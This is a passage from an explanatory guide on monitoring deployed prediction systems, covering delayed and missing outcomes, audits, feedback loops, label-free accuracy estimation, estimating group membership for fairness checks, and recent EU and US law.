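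According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, the usual logs have another gap. They record inputs, outputs and model versions, but not how people delegate work to a system and oversee it, which is where many serious failures come from.

### Outcomes that arrive late

A bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower will default. Suppose 6% of its borrowers default within a year, at an even pace. After three months, only 1.5% of a new group will have defaulted, and comparing that with last year's 6% would make the bank's lending model look much better than it is. The bank should compare groups the same length of time after their loans began, such as this year's three-month defaults with last year's. This gives an early reading, though the three-month figure is only a surrogate for the one-year figure.

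Delays can also differ between groups. If people in one group wait longer for a diagnosis, the system will appear to have missed fewer cases in that group until the diagnoses arrive.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some outcomes are never observed because the decision determines which ones can be, a problem known as *selective labels*. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a benefits agency seldom learns about fraud in claims it doesn't investigate.

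The people whose outcomes are known are not a random sample. Of two defendants with identical records, a judge may release only the one whose family came to court. If family support also makes people more likely to return to court, released defendants will return more often than jailed defendants with the same record would have, so testing a model only on released defendants will give too optimistic a picture of the jailed ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded reasons for decisions produces misleading evaluations.

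Treating unobserved outcomes as negative can make a system appear to work better for the group whose cases doctors overlook more often. Suppose two groups each have 70 patients with sepsis, and an alert flags 40 of them in each group. Doctors test everyone it flags. They also test 20 of the 30 missed patients in group A, but only 10 of the 30 in group B. The untested patients are recorded as not having sepsis, so recorded sensitivity is 40 of 60 (67%) in group A and 40 of 50 (80%) in group B, although the alert's true sensitivity is 40 of 70 (57%) in both.

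Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called *contraction*, which takes advantage of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns 100 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return. The stricter judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the 10 to whom the algorithm gives the highest risk. If 7 of those 10 failed to return, the remaining 80 include 11 failures, compared with the stricter judge's 14 at the same release rate. (A real comparison would need many more defendants.)

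Contraction works even if judges relied on information missing from the record, because random assignment gives them similar defendants. But it can't test the algorithm on people whom even the most lenient judge jailed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a similar limit on statistical corrections. If human experts find some cases so clear that they always decide them the same way, the data contain no outcomes for similar people, and reweighting can't supply those outcomes.

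### Random audits and how to weight them

The most direct remedy is to check some of the people the system didn't flag. Suppose a system scores 1,200 people and flags 200, of whom 40 turn out to be true cases, so the PPV is 20%. If nobody checks the other 1,000, sensitivity could be anything from about 4% (if all 1,000 are true cases) to 100% (if none are).

The organisation then checks a random 100 of the 1,000 unflagged people and finds three true cases. This suggests that the system missed about 30 people. Adding the 40 it caught gives about 70 true cases, so sensitivity is about 57% (40 ÷ 70). The organisation could not have estimated this by checking only flagged people.

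An estimate based on only three cases is imprecise, however. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to about 82 missed cases, which puts sensitivity between 33% and 85%. Checking 400 people and finding 12 cases would narrow the range to roughly 46% to 68%.

An auditor can often learn more from the same number of checks by concentrating on people just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely. The analysis must then allow for people's different chances of selection. *Inverse-probability weighting* does this by counting each true case as 1/p cases, where p is the probability that the audit would select that person:

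estimated missed cases = sum of 1/p over the audited, unflagged people who are true cases

sensitivity = flagged true cases ÷ (flagged true cases + estimated missed cases)

In the simple audit, p is 0.1 for everyone, so each of the three cases counts as 10. Suppose instead that 200 of the unflagged people have scores just below the threshold. The auditor checks 50 of them (p = 1/4) and 50 of the other 800 (p = 1/16), and finds five true cases in the first group and one in the second. The estimate is then 5 × 4 + 1 × 16 = 36 missed cases, and sensitivity is 53%. Without the weights, the six cases found in 100 checks would have given an estimate of 60 missed cases and a sensitivity of 40%.

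The estimate is fragile because one low-scoring person's weight accounts for 16 of the 36 missed cases. If the audit had picked someone else, the estimate would have been 20, and sensitivity 67%. The formula requires that everyone have some chance of selection, and that the organisation record p for each person when it draws the sample.

Auditors should apply the same standard to every file, ideally without seeing the score. If they search flagged files more thoroughly, they will find more cases there and overestimate sensitivity. They also need to check enough files from each group to estimate that group's missed cases, which is difficult when group data are missing.

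Audits can look wasteful because, in the simple example, it took about 33 checks to find each missed case, compared with five to find each true case among those flagged. The burden on people depends on the kind of check. Rereading a medical chart takes a reviewer's time but doesn't involve the patient, while a blood test is a small imposition. A fraud investigation is a larger one, and in a sample like this, 97 out of 100 people investigated would be honest. An agency could reasonably start with files it already has, keep paying people during the check, and tell them that it selected them at random.

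In some fields, auditing a decision means changing it. A bank can learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid only by lending to some of them, which helps those who repay but leaves others in debt. Few courts would release dangerous defendants at random. In such cases an organisation can limit randomisation to borderline decisions, or use existing differences between decision-makers, as contraction does. Either way, it will learn little about the people furthest from the threshold.

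### When a useful warning makes itself look wrong

An audit can find an outcome that nobody recorded, but not one that an action prevented. In a 2020 paper, Juan Perdomo, who later led the Wisconsin schools study, and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence what they predict, such as a dropout warning that leads a school to help the student. The problem mainly affects forecasts, not the detection of something already present. If software finds a tumour on a scan, for example, treating the tumour doesn't change whether it was there.

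*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses TREWS, a sepsis alert, as its example. TREWS estimates a patient's chance of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, if the patient receives only standard care. Once staff give flagged patients extra treatment, the hospital can no longer see how those patients would have fared with standard care alone.

Suppose a similar alert flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 would go into septic shock. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 20 of their 40 cases.

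| | No one acts on the alert | Staff act on the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Septic shock among flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Septic shock among other patients | 10 | 10 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The alert produced the same scores and spared 20 patients, but both measures fell. A hospital that watched only these measures might withdraw it.

The same effect can distort a comparison between groups. If nurses act on alerts for group A but ignore those for group B, PPV will fall only in group A. The alert will then look more accurate for group B, whose patients aren't benefiting from it.

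Retraining on outcomes the system has influenced can undo its benefit. For example, a hospital might treat anyone whose predicted risk of septic shock is above 30%. For one type of patient, treatment reduces the risk from 40% to 20%. The first model predicts 40%, so staff treat these patients and 20% go into shock. A model retrained on that data predicts 20%, so staff stop treating them and the risk returns to 40%. Each retrained model fits the data collected under the previous model, but its predictions are wrong once staff act on them.

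### When a harmful prediction makes itself come true

The reverse can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes this in the care of people in comas. If doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome, the patient dies. The death appears to confirm the prediction, even if the patient would have recovered.

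Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a harmful model can even become more accurate after release. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people who would have benefited.

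Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and used to treat them all. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive six months with treatment and 30 without it. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, so 20 more people die within six months. AUC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart and tumour growth therefore predicts survival better.

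A change in AUC therefore has no fixed meaning. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what such a change implies in a simple setting, where one yes-or-no feature determines the prediction and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Treatment before | Treatment with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |
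| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row, and a warning that prompts a new treatment is closest to the bottom row. In simulations, some harmful models raised AUC by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects. The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, and hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one. The table's creators recommend using it only to review models that hospitals released without a proper evaluation.

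They also prove that, in the same setting, if a model was calibrated on past data and is still calibrated after doctors start to follow it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. Stable calibration, which a monitoring team would normally welcome, can mean that the model is useless. The result applies to models that predict outcomes under the old treatment policy. It doesn't cover uses that don't affect the outcome, such as forecasting how many beds a ward will need.

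### Silent running, holdouts and causal adjustment

A hospital avoids these feedback effects while it runs the model silently, because scores that nobody sees can't influence care. But doctors still test only the patients they suspect of being ill, so selective labels remain. The results also go out of date, and a hospital that has switched the alert on can't return to silent running without turning the alert off for everyone.

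A *randomised holdout* keeps the system's output hidden for a small random group after release. Suppose an alert flags 2,000 patients a year, and the hospital hides it for a random 5% of them. If 40 of these 100 patients go into septic shock, the model's PPV under usual care is about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 50%. If only 20% of the flagged patients whose alerts are shown go into septic shock, the alert appears to be preventing about half of the cases. The hospital can therefore estimate the model's PPV and the alert's effect separately, whereas PPV calculated from live alerts reflects both.

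The holdout also leads to about 20 cases of septic shock a year that the alert would have prevented, so the hospital should end it once the alert's benefit is clear. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

*Causal adjustment* uses flagged patients who went untreated for ordinary reasons to estimate what would have happened to the treated ones without treatment, so nothing has to be withheld. Suppose 60 of 100 flagged patients have severe symptoms on record and 40 have mild ones. Staff treat 50 of the severe group and 20 of the mild group. Of the untreated patients, 6 of the 10 with severe symptoms and 4 of the 20 with mild ones go into septic shock.

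A simple count gives 10 of 30, or 33%. This is too low because the untreated patients tend to be less ill. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each untreated patient with severe symptoms as six people (60 ÷ 10) and each one with mild symptoms as two (40 ÷ 20). The estimated PPV without treatment is then (6 × 6 + 4 × 2) ÷ 100, or 44%.

The correction depends on two assumptions. One is that staff had no unrecorded reasons for treating some patients and not others. If nurses also treated people because they looked grey and confused, the untreated patients were healthier than their records suggest, and 44% is too low. Analysts cannot confirm this assumption from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, needs assumptions of this kind to obtain a single estimate.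 When decision-makers may know more than the record contains, it can establish only a range, and only for some measures.

The other assumption is that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that this assumption is more likely to fail when a model is accurate, since clinicians who trust a model follow it more consistently. The same problem arises when clinicians use a model to decide who should not be treated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If ECMO improved enough to save these patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it.

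Feng and colleagues compared monitoring methods in simulations where clinicians used a model's predictions of unplanned returns to hospital to decide who should have a follow-up appointment. The patients' true risks changed suddenly after the first 500 patients. A naive method, which ignored the effect of the appointments, was inconsistent across 12 scenarios. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when risks changed for everyone, partly because the model's positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began to use it. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

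Randomising the appointments sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes without one, because ordinary care already supplied more data on patients without appointments. The most powerful of the adjusted methods tested for predictions that were too extreme in any subgroup, so a check designed partly for fairness also detected general decline sooner. These results come from simulations of one task, and a hospital would need to repeat the simulations with its own treatment patterns.

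### Estimating accuracy without any outcomes

When outcomes are late or missing, some teams estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. The simplest method, *average confidence*, averages the probabilities the model assigns to its chosen answers, so an average of 0.85 gives an estimated accuracy of 85%. This works only if the model is calibrated on the new cases, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

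Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which has four steps:

1. Run the model on stored cases with known answers that it didn't see in training. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 right.
2. Give each case a confidence score. This can be the probability of the model's chosen answer, or a measure of how concentrated its probabilities are on a few answers.
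3. Find the cut-off that exactly 900 of the 1,000 scores exceed, such as 0.72.
4. Run the model on new cases without answers, and count the scores above the same cut-off. If 820 of 1,000 exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

Some answers above the confidence cut-off are wrong and some below it are right. The method relies on these two groups continuing to cancel out.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC mostly on image recognition. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after they calibrated the models on the original data.

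| Change in the images | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, photographs or drawings from new sources | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial blur and noise | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds within the same categories | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new kinds within the same categories | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was better every time, but its errors were largest for subpopulations missing from the training data. That is discouraging for fairness monitoring, because accuracy most needs checking for groups the developers left out, and an error of 11 to 18 points could easily hide a serious gap between groups.

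Recent work has reduced the errors without removing this weakness. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) introduced MOVAL in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. It adjusts the model's confidence separately for each possible answer and combines several confidence scores. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, they report errors 43% lower than earlier methods for real-world classification, and more than 50% lower for outlining objects in images. MOVAL can also estimate sensitivity and PPV. But they mainly considered changes in how images were acquired, such as a new scanner, and these are easier to handle than a new population.

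The errors also tend to overstate performance, which is the dangerous direction. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that methods based on average confidence do this when conditions change, and that the size of the error is closely related to how far the mix of the model's answers has shifted. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, attribute such failures to relying on a model's own outputs, whose biases grow under new conditions. Their method measures how far the model agrees with a second, more general one. It improved on earlier methods, though both models can still make the same mistake.

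### Which kinds of drift these estimates can detect

Label-free methods work best for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes doesn't. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for younger patients and 80% for older ones, and the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%. Reweighting the old results to match the new mix gives an estimated accuracy of 87.5%, down from 92%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimation methods commonly assume covariate shift. Reweighting also requires some stored cases that resemble each kind of new patient.

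Similar corrections exist for label shift, where a condition becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. But the analyst has to know which kind of shift has happened. Garg and colleagues give an example in which either kind could have produced the same new inputs, but the error rate would differ between the two. They also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift without further assumptions.

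These methods cannot detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. Suppose a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. The patients' temperatures and blood results are no different, so the model's scores and confidence don't change, and any accuracy estimate calculated from them will still be 90%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which examines monitoring for risk decisions with late outcomes, likewise treats confidence as a useful indicator only while the relation between inputs and outcomes holds.

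One compromise is to estimate performance from unlabelled data most of the time and collect labels when the estimate becomes too uncertain. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler et al., 2025) presents such a method, designed for gradual change and tested on school yearbook portraits taken over several decades. Its uncertainty can stay low after an abrupt change if the inputs still look familiar, so a hospital using it would still need to audit a few random cases every week, even when the estimates looked certain.

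## Finding out which groups are affected when group data are missing

Once a bank or hospital has collected outcomes, it can calculate a system's overall error rates. To calculate them for each group, it also needs to know who belongs to which group, and many organisations don't have that information. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of US credit card companies and car lenders, which must show that they don't discriminate by race but can't require applicants to state their race. They can only invite applicants to state it for compliance checks.

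An organisation that lacks group data can ask people which groups they belong to, look this up in another body's records, or estimate it from details such as name and address.

### Asking people and matching records

Asking people which groups they belong to lets them describe themselves or refuse to answer, but most don't answer. According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members. That is still many people, but they chose to answer and may differ from those who didn't.

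Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 people without the condition a system looks for. The system wrongly flags 500 people in group A (5%) and 1,000 in group B (10%). Wrongly flagged people in group B trust the organisation less, so only 3% of them answer a survey about their background, compared with 6% of everyone else. The survey gets responses from 600 people in group A and 570 in group B, including 30 wrongly flagged people in each group. The false positive rates therefore appear to be 5.0% and 5.3%, which hides most of the gap. A bigger survey with the same response rates would reduce random error but leave this bias unchanged.

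LinkedIn tried to correct for this by modelling who answers. The corrected estimates showed the right direction of bias, but its size was hard to calibrate, and each AI system would have needed its own correction. A smaller organisation may do better to choose a few hundred people at random and work hard to get answers from nearly all of them.

Matching records with another organisation's can cover people who would ignore a survey. A benefits agency that doesn't know which claimants are disabled could ask a health service or statistics office to match its files by identity number, or by name and date of birth. This requires a legal agreement and uses people's data for a purpose they may not have expected. Gaps in the other body's records also carry over to the matched data. For example, a register of disability payments omits disabled people who never claimed them. People who have moved or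 changed their name are harder to match. The agency can at least check whether the system flags unmatched people more often than matched people, since this doesn't require knowing anyone's group.

### Estimating race from a surname and address

The usual US method for estimating race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two sets of census figures: the racial make-up of people with a given surname, and where members of each racial group live. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is:

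P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ [the sum of the same product over all groups]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who are in the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in that area. The table shows the calculation for one woman, using invented figures and combining the smaller groups.

| Group | People with her surname | Members living in her area, per million nationally | Product | Probability |
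|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 40 | 20 | 18% |
| Black | 40% | 200 | 80 | 73% |
| All others | 10% | 100 | 10 | 9% |

Each probability is that group's product divided by 110, the sum of the three products. Based on her surname alone, she was more likely to be White than Black, but adding her address reversed that.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. Osoba and colleagues say this is probably false in practice. The assumption would fail, for instance, where families from one country settle in the same district. They also cite research showing that the method works less well for some age groups. Its six official categories are broad, and "Asian or Pacific Islander", for example, covers people with very different backgrounds. BISG also doesn't estimate disability, which names and addresses barely predict.

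US regulators have used BISG in enforcement. Chen and colleagues mention a case against a large car lender that ended in a $98 million fine. Critics pointed to studies in which the method overstated racial gaps, and Chen and colleagues set out to explain why.

### How probabilities distort a measured gap

Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. An analyst knows where each person lives, but not their group.

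One lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood, where 70% of group A and 30% of group B live, and nobody in the poor one. The true gap in approval rates is therefore 40 percentage points. If the analyst assigns each person to the likeliest group for their neighbourhood, everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as group A and everyone in the poor one as group B, so the measured gap is 100 points.

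The alternative is to weight people by their probability of belonging to each group. Each person in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, and each person in the poor one counts as the reverse. This gives the correct approval rates of 70% and 30%.

Weighting works here because the lender treats neighbours alike. The next table adds two lenders that don't. The second lender, also from Chen and colleagues, approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of group A and 30% of group B in the poor one. The third favours group A instead, approving 80% of group A and 70% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of group A and 20% of group B in the poor one.

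| Lender | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours group B among neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Favours group A among neighbours | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

For the third lender, weighting hides more than a quarter of the gap. This is the most worrying case, because treating neighbours differently by race is the kind of discrimination a regulator most wants to find. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a large sample:

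weighted rate − true rate = −(average covariance, within each area, between group membership and approval) ÷ (the group's share of the population)

The covariance in each of the third lender's neighbourhoods is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021. Each group is half of the population, so the weighted approval rate is 4.2 points too low for group A and 4.2 points too high for group B, which accounts for the missing 8.4 points.

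The researchers then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew applicants' race. They estimated race from location alone because the public data have no surnames. Assigning people to groups overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them.

Assigning only people whose group is nearly certain doesn't fix the first method. Raising the required probability from 50% to 90% increased the share of unassigned applicants from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. The overstatement was smaller at 50% only because two opposite errors happened to offset each other.

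Weighting avoids this bias when software makes the decision and the probabilities account for all the software's inputs, because people with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their race. This applies to flag rates, but error rates may still be biased because people with the same inputs can have different outcomes.

*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses *quantification*, which means estimating what share of people belong to a group without classifying each person. Suppose a lender approves 600 people and rejects 400, and an analyst estimates that group B makes up 20% of the approved and 45% of the rejected. That is 120 people approved and 180 rejected, so group B's estimated approval rate is 120 out of 300, or 40%. To make these estimates, the analyst still needs some data in which people's groups are known, and those people have to resemble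 the lender's applicants.

### Reporting the range of possible gaps

A single estimate can look more certain than the data justify. Kallus, Mao and Zhou's *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows how to calculate every gap consistent with what the analyst knows.

The second lender approved 73 people in the rich neighbourhood and 27 in the poor one. Only 30 people in the rich neighbourhood belong to group B, so at least 43 of the approvals there went to group A, and at most 70 did. In the poor neighbourhood, group A received between 0 and 27 approvals. Group A therefore received between 43 and 97 of the 100 approvals, and group B received the rest. Since each group has 100 members, the gap could be anything from −14 points (in group B's favour) to +94.

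In general, if a share *p* of an area belongs to a group and the lender approves a share *q* of the area, the share who are both in the group and approved lies between these limits, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

- lowest: p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative
- highest: the smaller of p and q

A range from −14 to 94 points doesn't show whether there is a problem, but it does show that the estimates of 18.4 and 46 both depended on an assumption. Better information about groups narrows the range. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group and approval rates stayed the same, the gap would be between 36 and 56 points. For the lender that treats neighbours alike, the gap can only be 40 points, because everyone in an area got the same decision.

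An analyst can also narrow the range by making an explicit assumption. For example, if the analyst assumes the third lender never favours group B over its neighbours, the weighted estimate of 21.6 points becomes a minimum. The method also works for differences between groups in sensitivity and specificity. The ranges account for missing group data but not for chance, so they should be wider when the sample is small.

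### Small and overlapping groups

Probabilities work worst for small groups. Suppose 100,000 people without the condition include 1,000 members of a small group. BISG gives these members an average 30% probability of belonging to the group, and the other 99,000 people an average of 0.7%. The probabilities add up to about 1,000, the group's correct size, but roughly 700 of that comes from people outside the group.

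If the system wrongly flags 20% of the group and 5% of everyone else, regardless of their names and addresses, the weighted estimates are about 9.5% and 5.1%, so a 15-point gap appears to be about 4 points. For a group this small, a survey of known members, perhaps arranged with a community organisation, may be more informative than membership probabilities for the whole population, although the people surveyed may not be typical of the group.

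Checking one attribute at a time can miss a gap. Suppose an alert catches 90% of sepsis cases among men in group A and women in group B, but only 70% among women in group A and men in group B. If all four sets of patients are the same size, sensitivity is 80% for men, women, group A and group B, and the 20-point difference appears only when sex and group are checked together.

Combining characteristics quickly produces many small groups. Six racial categories, two sexes, four age bands and disability status (yes or no) make 96 groups. A hospital with 4,800 sepsis cases would have an average of 50 in each, and far fewer in some. It could choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints or earlier research, and pool several years of data for the smallest.

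### Measuring gaps without revealing anyone's group

LinkedIn measures racial gaps in its ranking systems using two teams that never see each other's data. The testing team holds the race probabilities, and the product team holds the model's scores and outcomes. Osoba and colleagues describe the process, which works roughly as follows:

1. The testing team calculates BISG probabilities and combines them with members' survey answers, which it has first altered at random. It also limits probabilities that are close to certainty.
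2. Each team encrypts the member identifiers with its own key. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so the teams can match records without seeing each other's lists.
3. The product team encrypts each member's result, such as 1 for someone the system wrongly flagged and 0 for anyone else.
4. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's probability of belonging to a group, and adds these up. It does the same with a column of ones to get the group's size. *Additive homomorphic encryption* makes this possible without decrypting anything.
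5. The testing team multiplies both totals by the same random number and sends them back. The product team decrypts them and divides one by the other, which cancels the random number.

Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of belonging to a group, and the system wrongly flagged the first and last. The probabilities add up to 0.7 for the wrongly flagged members and 1.0 for all three. If the random number multiplying both totals is 50, the product team sees 35 and 50, and learns only that the group's rate of wrong flags is 70%.

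Randomly changing some survey answers protects the people who gave them. With six categories and one possible privacy setting (ε = 2), the team would keep a true answer about 60% of the time and switch it to each of the other five about 8% of the time. No altered answer proves anyone's race, but the team can still correct the totals for the changes. After each test, LinkedIn deletes all data on individual members. An earlier paper on the system, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), adds that members can opt out, though this again makes the sample partly self-selected.

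LinkedIn has used the system on two of its ranking models, so the approach is practical on a large scale. But encryption doesn't make the probabilities more accurate, and Osoba and colleagues say they still need to calibrate BISG for LinkedIn's members. The company's rule for detecting bias can also miss a real difference, because LinkedIn reports a significant gap only if the groups' confidence intervals don't all overlap.

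LinkedIn's published formula for false positives also differs from the usual one, because it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the number in the whole group, not just those without the condition. If two groups both have a false positive rate of 10% by the usual formula, but base rates of 10% and 50%, LinkedIn's formula gives 9% and 5% only because their base rates differ.

Other companies rely on trusted outsiders. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Airbnb measures whether hosts accept guests of different races equally often. An outside partner estimates guests' race from data that Airbnb has made less identifiable. The protections include *k-anonymity*, which makes each record identical to at least *k* − 1 others on the details that could identify someone. In December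 2022, Airbnb reported that guests perceived as White succeeded in about 94% of booking attempts, compared with about 91% for guests perceived as Black. Meta also uses outside partners to measure how fairly it delivers advertisements, but it adds random noise to the totals instead of to individual records.

An operator can also run an outsider's tests on its own computers and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for journalists studying its welfare fraud model. The outsider never holds personal data, but has to trust that the operator ran the right code on the right files. Totals can still reveal facts about individuals. Suppose one table shows that the system wrongly flagged 12 of 41 disabled claimants, and a second table, which omits one of those claimants, shows 11 of 40. Anyone who knows which claimant was omitted can tell that the system wrongly flagged that person. LinkedIn guards against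 this by setting minimum group sizes and banning certain measurements, but the smallest groups may then go unmeasured.

### The privacy objection

Even a well-protected measurement creates information that could do harm. Osoba and colleagues list several risks: someone may identify individuals from the results, an organisation may reuse the data to discriminate, and people may lose trust in the organisation. These harms most affect the groups the measurement is meant to protect, and they grow as the organisation collects more data and keeps it longer. When race is estimated, the estimate may also be wrong, and the person may never learn of it.

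Not collecting group data doesn't remove unequal treatment, and it makes that treatment impossible to see. The care-management score from the earlier section didn't use race as an input, yet it selected Black patients only when they were sicker than White patients. Researchers could show this only because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

The objection is a stronger argument against permanent records than against measurement. LinkedIn chose to recreate race estimates for each test rather than store them, even in encrypted or deliberately altered form. An organisation can also limit the data it holds by surveying a random sample once. But measurement helps people only if the organisation acts on the results, so one with no intention of correcting a gap has little justification for asking people about their race or health.

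### The law in late 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The ban doesn't cover sex or age, so organisations can compare men and women more easily than ethnic groups. Estimating ethnicity from names doesn't necessarily avoid the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it can also cover data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly.

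Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act originally made an exception for processing sensitive data to detect bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July, according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Organisations that use high-risk systems, or that provide or use other AI systems, can now also process sensitive data to find and correct bias.

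They may do so only where strictly necessary, a standard that EU data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep, as the National Law Review reported in January. They must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and strong privacy measures such as pseudonymisation are in place.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
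- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The ban on access by others could make it harder to use a trusted third party, and Article 4a doesn't specify whether sending encrypted data would violate the ban. Because of the deletion rule, a hospital that wants to check later whether a gap has returned may have to keep only group totals or collect the data again. The wider permission doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

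A separate proposal would change the GDPR itself. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, but the proposal is not yet law.

US lenders are under less pressure than before to look for unintended gaps between groups. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to recognise *disparate impact*. Under this test, a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed a protected group without a legitimate business reason, even if the lender hadn't meant to discriminate. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test and stated that the Act doesn't recognise such liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

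NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that the change follows a 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to drop disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The change doesn't forbid lenders to measure gaps, and intentional discrimination remains illegal. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own lending laws.

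Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, brought by the National Urban League and a state association of community development organisations.

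## Measuring gaps between groups and setting alarms

Once an organisation has outcomes and group data, it can calculate all the fairness measures described so far. But it can't require every measure to be equal across groups, because some of them can't be equal at the same time when base rates differ. It therefore has to decide which gap matters most before it sets an alarm.

### Why the measures conflict

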